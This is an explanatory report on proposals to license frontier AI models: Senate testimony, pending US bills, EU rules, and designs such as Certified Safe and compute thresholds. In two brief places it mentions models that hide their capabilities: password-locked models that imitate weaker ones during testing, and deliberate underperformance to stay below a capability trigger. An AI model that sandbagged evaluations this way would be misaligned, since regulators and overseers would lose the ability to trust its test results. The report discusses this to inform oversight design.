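# Licensing frontier AI models: what governance scholars propose and what they object to

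## What is a licence for a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest capability of its time and might pose severe risks to public safety. Examples in 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. To train such a model, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to process a vast body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights start as random values, and by the end of training the model can write software or pass a bar exam. The developer then deploys the model by letting customers use it over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to download and modify (an open-weight model).

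Since 2023 a number of academics, think-tank researchers and legislators have proposed requiring developers to get the government's permission for one or both of these steps. In this debate, a licence is permission that a developer must hold before the activity starts and that the government can refuse or take away. Some schemes called licensing lack one of these features.

### Permission, conditions, revocation

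A licence differs from nearly all other forms of regulation because it requires prior permission. The activity is unlawful until an agency agrees to it, so if the agency does nothing, the model stays unreleased, and the developer must make the case for release. It matters how firmly a statute sets that default. When Congress first made American firms submit evidence of a new drug's safety, in 1938, it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject the drug, after which the firm could sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for certifying AI models much as the US government certifies aircraft, recounts that amendments in 1962 gave the agency 180 days and added a requirement for trials of effectiveness.

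Conditions are what the developer must do to get and keep the licence. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, suggests security against theft and leaks, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before deployment, and monitoring after release. Smith includes monitoring because Smith expects many models to show abilities and faults that the tests missed.

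A licence's conditions have force because the agency can revoke the licence. It can then take the product off the market without first proving in court that anybody came to harm. Revocation works better when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can switch the model off the day it loses the licence. If the developer has already published the weights, revocation does not remove the copies on other people's computers.

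Much of the literature discusses a narrower kind of licensing called approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and the regulator can block the next step based on the results. Drug approval works this way, and *Certified Safe* would extend the method to AI. Not all licensing is approval regulation, since an agency could license a developer for having competent managers and secure buildings without seeing any tests of its models.

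### What other rules would ask of the same developer

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it on 1 March. The kind of rule that applies determines what the developer must do before then.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | When | Can it release on 1 March if the government does not respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell a government body that the model, or the developer, exists | Before release or soon after, as the rule provides | Yes |
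| Disclosure | Publish information on training data, known limits and test results, or hand it to regulators and customers | Usually at release | Yes |
| Auditing | Let an outside examiner check the model or the company's safety practices | Before release, or at intervals | Yes, unless another rule makes a clean audit a condition of release |
| Liability | Pay compensation if the model does harm and a court holds the developer responsible | After the harm | Yes |
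| Stop order | Withdraw or restrict the model if the government so orders | Once the government has found a danger | Yes |
| Licence | Apply, supply the evidence the agency asks for, wait for the decision, then keep to the conditions | Before release, and for as long as the model is in use | No |

Audits are the hardest form of oversight to distinguish from licensing. If the law lets a developer release a model only with a clean report from an approved auditor, and the auditor can withhold that report, the auditor is in effect issuing licences. An audit that only produces a document for customers and regulators to read is closer to disclosure.

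Liability also influences a developer before March, if only because the developer fears having to pay damages. Smith attributes support for licensing to a worry that certain advanced models could cause harms too severe to leave to a system that acts only afterwards. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The worry applies much less to ordinary harms, for which a court can order a developer to pay compensation.

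### Which stage, and whose licence

A development licence is permission a developer needs before starting a large training run. A deployment licence is permission to release a trained model widely. In the example above, requiring a deployment licence could delay the launch on 1 March, while requiring a development licence could have delayed the whole project before the developer spent money on training.

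Smith adds a still earlier point of control, the data centre. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied the hardware, would hold a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model there, and later for a deployment licence to offer the model to customers. An agency could instead issue a single licence, either before development begins, with duties that continue through deployment, or only for deployment, with a review of how safely the developer had trained the model.

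The case for requiring a licence before training rests largely on the risk of theft. *Certified Safe* points out that a trained model amounts to a single computer file, and anyone who copies it has what the developer spent a fortune to make, even if the developer never releases it. A deployment licence comes too late to prevent such theft, and may also leave the developer free to use a dangerous model inside its own company. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator has to judge the developer's plans, its security and a forecast of what the model will be able to do, which are weaker evidence than a test result.

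A licence can also attach to different things. It can cover an activity, such as one training run or the release of one model. Or it can cover the company, which may then train and release what it likes so long as it keeps to its conditions. Older American regimes show the range:

- Aviation: the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft after ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer may then build and sell that design.
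- Medicines: FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug, using the results of laboratory studies and clinical trials.
- Nuclear power: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant, traditionally with one permit to build it and a separate licence to run it.
- Banking: a bank needs a charter before it opens, and supervisors look at its owners, managers and capital, not at each loan.

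The effect of revocation depends on whether the licence covers a model or a company. If an agency withdraws approval of one model, the developer can fall back on its previous one. If the agency withdraws the company's licence, the developer must stop all the work the licence covers. This is a more serious threat, but its severity may also make an agency reluctant to carry it out.

### How the debate began

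The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

The idea of licensing frontier models reached a much wider public on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher often critical of the industry. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session, he wanted the agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to be able to revoke the licence. He also called for independent audits and specific tests that a model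 must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not envision a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman answered that the models of the day did not need one. He was thinking of systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area.

Marcus asked for something closer to approval regulation. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a product reaches a hundred million people, in which the developer must show why the benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Senator Lindsey Graham used the example of nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant, and favoured an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI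 through existing agencies, though under pressure from Graham she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Four months later the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework for a law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* dates the announcement to 8 September 2023 and reports that Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of the year. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing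 before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licences, and its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules.

The framework does not mention revoking a licence, and it does not settle whether a company needs one before training a model or only before releasing it. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, interprets the framework as requiring companies to receive a licence, not just apply for one. That is the natural reading, since there would otherwise be little point in auditing applicants, but the senators left many of the details to a bill.

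### The law at the start of December 2026

No federal statute appears to require a licence to train or release a frontier model, though pending bills would create one. The fullest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It includes every part of a licence, for both training and release. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, the government would have to approve each model before deployment, and offenders could lose their authorisation to operate. The bill, which remains in committee, would also ban any system more capable than people across most intellectual tasks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president remains in office, and the law firm Crowell &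 Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

Several rival bills would create stop orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two lead authors was reworking it and might go ahead without the other. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a developer reports a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft is weaker still, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker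 Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The developer in the example could release on 1 March under any of the three. In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That power would amount to a licence only if developers had to wait for clearance.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it does not require them to get anyone's approval. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a federal executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Developers may still need the government's consent in practice when no statute requires it, which is known as de facto licensing.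 The restrictions that the US government placed on released models in June 2026 raise that possibility.

The European Union's AI Act comes nearer to a licence than anything in federal law. A developer must notify the European Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), which is registration. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, which resembles the conditions of a licence. The Commission can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing, which resembles revocation. But the developer does not need permission before putting the model on the European market, and the Commission must find a reason to intervene. A cautious company might well consult the Commission first, so the Act could work more like a licence in practice.

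### The two camps

Supporters of licensing hold that some harms from frontier models would be too large to repair, and that developers know far more about their models than any government does. They argue that making developers prove beforehand that a model is safe addresses both problems. *Certified Safe* adds that there would be few models to examine, because few companies can afford to train them. Critics doubt that the government could run such a system. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief by eleven researchers published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that licensing needs a dedicated agency and agreed testing standards, which would take months or years to set up. It also warns that licensing could burden smaller developers and concentrate the market. The researchers prefer incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, though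 they raise many of the same doubts about registration, disclosure and auditing.

Quite a few people fit neither camp. Smith recommends that Congress consider licensing but warns in the same article that overcomplicated rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. The executive director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has said only that the country may need a new body to license AI software. Ties to industry don't reliably predict someone's position, since OpenAI and IBM took opposite sides at the same hearing. But those ties matter when reading the early proposals, because several of the people who wrote them worked for companies that would need the licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarises the best-known white paper of 2023, which treats licensing only as a possibility and had co-authors employed by Google DeepMind,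 OpenAI and Microsoft. The three call suspicion of that arrangement "healthy".

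## What licensing regimes have researchers proposed?

A 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues discusses licensing in only about a page, but that page covers most of the choices involved in designing a licence. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some co-authors came from AI companies, including three of the six lead authors. According to a note on the title page, the 24 people listed do not all endorse every claim.

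### Licensing as a last resort

The white paper treats licensing as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. A government could begin by encouraging companies to certify themselves. If that was not enough, a supervisory authority could publicly name developers that broke the standards, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. Licensing would require developers to get approval in advance instead of only penalising them after a violation.

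Anderljung and colleagues think licensing is warranted only if there is evidence that an activity could cause large-scale harm and if other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They did not want licences for the models of 2023, because the burden on developers could have been out of proportion to the risk. They give examples of abilities that would change their minds, such as letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon. But they admit it is unclear where to draw the line, so people who accept their whole argument could still disagree about whether licensing should start today.

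The paper is just as tentative about what should trigger the licensing requirement, and it mentions two options without recommending either. One simple option is to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the group would rather cover any project that aims to develop new and broad abilities, so that nobody has to decide first whether a model is dangerous.

To get a deployment licence, and to keep it, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. In the initial set that the paper proposes, the developer assesses which dangerous abilities the model has and how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. Outside experts examine the model too, with enough time and access to do more than a token check. The results then determine how freely the developer may release the model. The paper illustrates this with four imaginary systems:

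- A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology, and some high-school ones, poses no severe risk. The developer can release it without restrictions under these rules.
- An assistant that reads and summarises the biology literature as well as a person, but has no new insights, poses no severe risk that anyone has found. Because the assessors can't be sure, the developer might have to keep the weights away from risky customers and watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
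- An assistant that helps to create vaccines might also be able to predict which pathogens would escape the immunity that vaccines give. The developer would need strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities and bans on certain uses.
- An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and order its manufacture by itself, should stay unreleased. The developer should protect it from thieves and consider deleting it.

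After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a deployment licence would be enough for the most dangerous models. They point out that a model could be stolen or used internally, that developers give models to paid testers well before launch, and that a developer might never release a model but sell what it invents. To get a development licence, a developer might have to secure its models, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each training run before starting it. An agency could check these measures before there was a model to test, because they concern how the company works.

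The US government already controls some research in a similar way. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, go through a security assessment and accept inspections. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate.

The white paper leaves open which agency would issue the licences. It also raises most of the objections that critics make to licensing. If a government acts too early, its rules may lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Heavy rules could defeat their purpose by slowing research into making AI safer. A regulator that knows less than the companies may end up serving their interests, and licences could concentrate power in the few companies that hold them. Regulators might also widen the definition of a dangerous ability until it covered harmless models. Officials could abuse the power to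 block a model, particularly under a corrupt or authoritarian government.

The paper proposes remedies for regulatory capture and the burden on small firms: subsidies for smaller developers, regular reviews by independent experts, and a waiting period before a regulator's staff can take jobs at the companies they used to oversee. It only raises questions about abuse by governments, such as where to put the authority and what checks to place on it.

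In an online discussion after publication, Anderljung went further than the paper, writing that something like licensing would be needed for deployment, and ideally for decisions to train especially risky models as well. Cloud companies, for instance, might have to check that a customer buying a very large amount of computing power held a licence. He thought the paper's recommendations were weaker partly because it had so many authors, and he considered a broad coalition worth the compromise. But he also saw a problem with imposing rules while the safety requirements behind them were so undeveloped.

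Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, had asked for licensing a month before Altman did. On 19 April 2023 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States needed "a licensing regime, a governance system of guardrails" for the models that companies were building, as Anderljung and colleagues quote him. Under his proposal, models would need certain guarantees of security before deployment, and developers could not freely share the larger and more capable ones with the world, "including to our competitors". Publishing a model's weights shares it freely, so his regime would probably have ended open-weight releases above whatever size and capability the government chose. Matheny worried mainly that rivals and criminals would get hold of American models, while the white paper gives as much weight to what a model might do in the hands of ordinary customers.

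### One model's path through *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* describes what a licensing agency would do from week to week in more detail than the other proposals, and Matheny and the white paper don't describe this at all. Cole Salvador wrote *Certified Safe* in 2024 as a Harvard undergraduate, with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, and he lists no tie to an AI developer. He proposes a Federal AI Administration, which he places in the Department of Energy for the sake of concreteness, and takes most of its procedures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

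Under Salvador's proposal, a developer planning a new chatbot model would talk informally with the agency, while its engineers were still settling the design, about which features they could later show to be safe. The developer would then report how much computing it planned to use. Salvador sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, more than any model was known to have used when he wrote, so a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be covered. A model below the threshold would normally need nothing more from the agency, but officials could still call it in if it fell just short or had an unusual design.

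The agency next appoints a board of its own senior staff and independent machine-learning experts, which decides whether the model passes each later gate. The developer cannot start training until the board approves its application. In the application, the developer must fully describe the model, the training data and the timetable, and must also describe the safeguards it will use during training and the security of every data centre that will hold the model.

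Salvador would also require the developer to predict, within a stated margin, how well the model will perform at each of its checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. For example, the developer might predict that halfway through training, the model will solve 40% to 50% of a set of hard programming problems. If the board finds the reasoning behind the forecast unconvincing, it would probably reject the application. The developer has some reason to be honest, because a forecast that is too high means paying for security it doesn't need, while one that is too low may lead the agency to interrupt training later.

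The board is persuaded, and training begins. At the halfway point the model solves 70% of the problems, which is better than expected, so the developer has to revise its remaining forecasts. Salvador does not insist that the developer explain the surprise, which may be impossible. He wants it to restore the agency's confidence, either by making new predictions that prove correct or by arguing that the surprise is harmless. If the new forecasts point to a much more capable model, the developer must tighten its security and safeguards. In an extreme case the board can halt the training. Salvador's example is a model that is already as good as any in the world a third of the way through training, and that the developer expects to improve a lot more.

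The months of training also leave time to plan the tests. The agency takes the lead on the certification basis, which lists everything the model must satisfy before release, and the developer on the certification plan, which lists the experiments that will show the model meets those requirements. Some requirements would apply to every model that the public can use, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. Others would be specific to the model in question. If the checkpoints suggest that it will be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey the files in which websites list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Aircraft certification also uses special conditions of this kind, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

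When training ends, the developer hands over the final model and the two documents, and then runs the tests. The agency has the weights, so it can repeat any experiment the developer has done. Salvador suggests that the agency repeat a sample of the tests without telling the developer which ones, and build a private set of its own. Testers should try to bring out the worst behaviour a user could get from the model in its planned setting. For requirements that are too abstract for a single test, the developer writes a structured argument that breaks a general claim about safety into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

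Suppose the model fails a requirement because testers can still get it to write convincing scam emails. The board can ask for more evidence or decide that the model does not meet the requirement in its present form. The developer can then retrain the model and repeat a large sample of the earlier tests, or ask to release it in a narrower setting where the requirement does not apply. Salvador expects that developers will often prefer the narrower release. A refusal would therefore tend to start another round of negotiation, and the model would stay off the market until the board was satisfied.

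Approval comes with two more documents. A deployment card states where and how the developer may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Instructions for continued safety require the developer, after release, to help the agency retest the model as people discover new ways to draw out its abilities, report harmful incidents and near misses, give notice before adjusting the model to fix a safety problem, and let inspectors in. The approval does not need regular renewal, but if inspectors find that the developer has dropped a required safeguard, the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the approval.

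Salvador thinks the regime could be introduced in stages. A first version could require approval only before release, and the agency could add approval before training when theft became a more serious danger. He thinks even a very light approval requirement might be useful. If an agency simply accepted a developer's test records as true, the developer would still have a reason to run more tests in the hope of a faster decision.

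### The obstacles Salvador names himself

*Certified Safe* lists 13 obstacles to its own scheme and grades all but one of them. Salvador calls an obstacle shallow if he is fairly sure that it is not a serious barrier, deep if the scheme cannot succeed without a lot more work on it, and blurry if nobody can yet tell. He finds five deep ones:

- A developer could secretly deploy a model. It might copy a newly trained model for its own engineers to use, or get one model approved and release another. Researchers have also shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password, so the agency might test a disguised model.
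- Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a technology whose dangers are still so poorly understood. Even if each item on the list dealt with one danger, several safeguards could fail together in a way that no item covered.
- A developer may be unable to prove that its model meets the requirements, because tests of AI models are not yet reliable enough.
- The compute threshold will drift out of date. As chips and training methods improve, more and more developers will be able to afford a model above the threshold, and dangerous models will need less computing and may slip beneath it.
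- The delay could cost the United States its lead in AI. Salvador thinks that no company's lead in this industry lasts longer than a year, so even a short approval process might be too slow.

The four blurry obstacles mostly concern whether the agency could trust the evidence it receives and hire people able to judge it. Developers might falsify test results, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only in the laboratory. They might also quietly drop required safeguards. The agency might struggle to recruit, since only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government. It might also never be able to quantify the risks. The FAA can cap expected casualties from the hazards of a commercial space launch at 0.0001, but AI developers have no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a figure.

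Salvador considers three obstacles to licensing shallow. He thinks that training a huge model in secret would be hard because few data centres can do it, that high costs should keep the number of firms small, and that subsidies could help new firms pay to apply. He doesn't rate the last obstacle, which is that another approach to regulation might work better.

These grades are one person's judgement, and two of them are hard to reconcile. The number of firms is a shallow problem only while training above the threshold stays expensive, and Salvador's worry about the threshold is that such training will get cheaper. The agency could raise the threshold to limit its workload, but then it would risk missing dangerous models.

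The more damaging gap is that Salvador does not list the requirements a model would have to meet, even though the rest of the process checks models against them. He says an adequate list would probably be longer than his whole report. Such requirements can be as exact as the aviation rule that a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Salvador suggests that early requirements for AI might have to be broader principles, which an agency can write sooner but will find harder to apply evenly. He still concludes that none of the obstacles looks insurmountable.

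He also makes a good point that needing frequent approvals gives developers a reason not to cheat. The best AI models are out of date within about a year, so a developer always needs its next approval soon. If the agency catches it cheating, the agency may take longer over the next application and demand more evidence, and the developer could fall behind its competitors. Boeing had less reason to worry about such delays when it misled the FAA about the 737 MAX, because an aircraft maker depends less on frequent new designs.

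### Licences that start from present harms

Other scholars propose licensing because of the harm AI already does to people applying for jobs, loans or benefits. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that governments have relied too heavily on rules that take effect after harm is done. Someone whom an automated system treats unfairly may never find out, and may have few ways to put it right. Malgieri and Pasquale would require developers to justify a high-risk system before anyone uses it.

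Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the developer would have to show a licensing agency that the system is secure, accurate, free of discrimination and appropriate for its purpose, and that people can correct its mistakes. The developer would bear the burden of proof throughout. Malgieri and Pasquale regard the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at such a regime in high-risk areas. They would widen its scope, strengthen its requirements and make the justification process more open to the public.

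The requirement that a system be appropriate goes beyond anything in the safety proposals. Suppose a company sells software that judges job applicants' honesty from their facial expressions. An agency that looked only for catastrophic risks would have no objection. An agency applying Malgieri and Pasquale's test could refuse a licence even if the software worked as advertised, on the ground that employers should not choose people this way.

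*Safe before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, falls between the two groups. Like the white paper, it deals with foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. But it covers harm to people and society in general, including everyday harm. Drawing on the FDA's example, Stein and Dunlop want developers to prove that a model is safe before it reaches the market, and the regulator to keep watching it afterwards.

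*Certified Safe* describes Stein and Dunlop's study as the most intensive earlier treatment of the subject, though one that stops short of a detailed design. It also relies on their account of the FDA. The agency can inspect a drug company's data, processes and systems at will, and it keeps reviewing safety data every six to twelve months after approval. Companies must report failures and injuries to a central registry. Stein and Dunlop's case depends on this access to information at least as much as on the power to refuse approval. How well the drug model suits AI is disputed.

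The two groups share some aims, since *Certified Safe* would also test models for bias and misinformation. They differ most in coverage. A program that ranks job applications needs far less than 10^26 FLOP, so Salvador's agency would not cover it, even if it discriminated heavily. A licence for high-risk uses would cover that program but might miss a frontier model that its developer had not yet sold for any particular purpose. Malgieri and Pasquale's agency would also have many more applicants, because many companies make software for hiring, lending or medicine.

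But that agency would find the evidence easier to judge. People have measured hiring discrimination for decades, and there is a body of law about it. Under the safety proposals, a regulator would have to judge the risk of disasters that have not happened. Those proposals also involve more secrecy. Salvador would exempt developers' technical details from freedom-of-information requests and limit how many officials could access the weights, while Malgieri and Pasquale want the public to be able to see why an agency allowed a system.

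### Proposals aimed at Congress

In April 2024 the advocacy group Center for AI Policy published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a new federal agency to sort AI systems by how much concern they raise. Developers of systems in the upper tiers would need a permit before going ahead, and would have to satisfy the agency that the system posed no major security risk. A fast track would exempt developers of plainly harmless systems, such as self-driving car software, with little paperwork. The bill would also add stricter liability and emergency powers. It is much closer to *Certified Safe* than to the white paper, which would delay licensing until there was more evidence of danger.

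In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton, who advises on AI policy at Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, proposes requiring every developer to submit its frontier models for review before releasing them in the United States. A model that failed the review could not be released. Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is still theoretical but says that the abilities that could cause it, especially in hacking, already exist. The amount of training and the model's abilities would together determine which models count as frontier models, though he gives no figures for either.

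Independent evaluators would assess whether a model is safe to release. They would consult the intelligence agencies, since the answer might depend on classified information. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model before the general public. Any decision to block a model would, as far as possible, be reversible and expire after a set time. Reviewers would publish as much of their reasoning as they could.

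Sexton would let Congress choose who decides. It could pick the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models developers volunteer, or private auditors that the government would license and developers would pay. He warns that a government body might be slow and open to pressure from the White House, and that auditors might approve whatever their clients sent them. Either way, he wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Salvador made the same request in March 2026, in a paper he co-wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank.

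The FRONTIER Act would also use private auditors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. But Sexton thinks the bill leaves out the essential step, because it would not require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

Sexton says he does not want to give the government a standing veto over new models. He argues that it already has one, because the White House can stop a release with export controls, as it did in June 2026. But a mandatory review that a model can fail is also a veto, whoever carries it out. Sexton would change how the government uses its veto, replacing improvised decisions with a process in which developers are treated alike and decisions are explained.

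His proposal also drops a goal of the earlier ones. Evaluations would run throughout development, but developers would need permission only to release a model, so the permit wouldn't cover theft or internal use, the white paper's main reasons for considering a development licence. Congress may well find a release licence easier to pass, though, since it wouldn't require permission for training.

### The proposals compared

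| Proposal | What triggers the licence | Stage | What the applicant must show | Who decides | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | A risk of large-scale harm that other rules cannot handle; 10^26 FLOP is one possible test | Release, and possibly training | That it meets safety standards; for training, good security and risk management | A government agency, not named | No wide release, or no training run |
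| Matheny's testimony | Size and capability | Before deployment or free sharing | Guarantees of security | The government | No deployment or free sharing |
| *Certified Safe* | More than 10^26 FLOP, with some flexibility | Training and release, then monitoring | Accurate forecasts and secure sites; then test results for every listed requirement | A board within a new federal agency | More evidence, a changed model or a narrower release; otherwise the model stays off the market |
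| *Safe before Sale* | Being a foundation model | Before sale, with oversight before and after | That the model is safe | A regulator with powers like the FDA's | No sale |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | High-risk use, whatever the size of the model | Before use | Security, accuracy, non-discrimination, appropriateness and correctability | Licensing agencies | No use |
| Center for AI Policy bill | A place in the upper tiers of concern | Before the developer goes ahead | No major security risk | A new federal agency | No permit, so the developer cannot go ahead |
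| Sexton | Amount of training and capability | Release, with evaluation before and after | That the model is safe to release | CAISI or licensed private auditors | No release, for a limited time where possible |

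## Which models or companies would need a licence?

The debate over who should need a licence centres on four kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the developer's spending or revenue, and a decision by officials to single out a model or company.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the developer can know | How to stay just under it | Whom it wrongly covers | Whom it misses |
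|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total number of operations in training | Before training, as an estimate | Train a small model on a large model's answers, or spend the computation after training | Developers of large models that turn out to be harmless | Developers of small models with dangerous skills |
| Tested capability | What the model can do in tests | Part of the way through training, or after it | Choose weak tests, or make the model do badly on purpose | Developers whose models do well in tests but could do little harm in practice | Developers whose tests fail to bring out a dangerous skill |
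| Spending or revenue | The size of the developer | Before training, from its budget or last year's accounts | Split the company, or move spending to another firm | Big companies whose models pose little risk | Small firms, including those that build on somebody else's model |
| Designation | Whatever officials think matters | When officials decide, often after release | Keep a low profile, or limit the number of users | Companies that officials dislike | Developers that officials haven't noticed |

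### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most detailed case for compute thresholds. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Anderljung. A developer can calculate a model's training compute by multiplying the speed of the chips by their number and the time they run. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of them would take about six months to reach 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost about $70 million.

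They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities allow more harm, but each of these links is loose. They prefer compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. For a given training method, a developer also can't use less compute without making its model worse. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares academics and small firms.

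Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it studies the ecological risk in depth. Heim and Koessler think cruder measures should generally trigger lighter duties.

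*Certified Safe* mostly fits that principle, since it uses compute only to decide who must apply. A development licence fits less well, because the developer must pay for an application and wait for a decision before anyone has evidence about the model itself. Heim and Koessler do accept some precautions at that stage, such as strong security, if the developer can drop them once the model proves harmless.

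They offer no formula for setting the threshold. In July 2024 a threshold of 10^25 covered a handful of existing models, probably including GPT-4, while no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 takes in more harmless models than one of 10^26, which may miss dangerous ones. According to Heim and Koessler, the advances that would put Salvador's threshold out of date could be a reason to lower a threshold, if dangerous models come to need less compute, or to raise it, if more small firms exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. With that many models, an agency that had expected to examine a few a year would need a much larger staff or a higher threshold.

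### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere at the time, and Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay. She also co-wrote the 2023 white paper.

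Hooker points out that small models have been catching up with much larger ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights) rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits better data and training methods for much of this progress.

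These comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they measure size by parameter count, and a small model trained on enough text can use a lot of compute. The small models also beat only some large models, not the best ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

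Her argument that the rules did not explain how to count compute is stronger. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a few of their parts to process each question, and a developer might count the training compute for all the parts or only for those in use. Thresholds for particular fields create further loopholes. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's since-revoked order on AI, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A developer could keep that data below half of the total and face the general threshold of 10^26 instead, which is a thousand times higher. Compute also doesn't reflect safety training. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models still fall on the same side of the threshold.

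Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a ranking. Each year, regulators would score models on several measures, including tests for the risks that worry the government, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The threshold would then move with the technology, and regulators would have a steadier workload.

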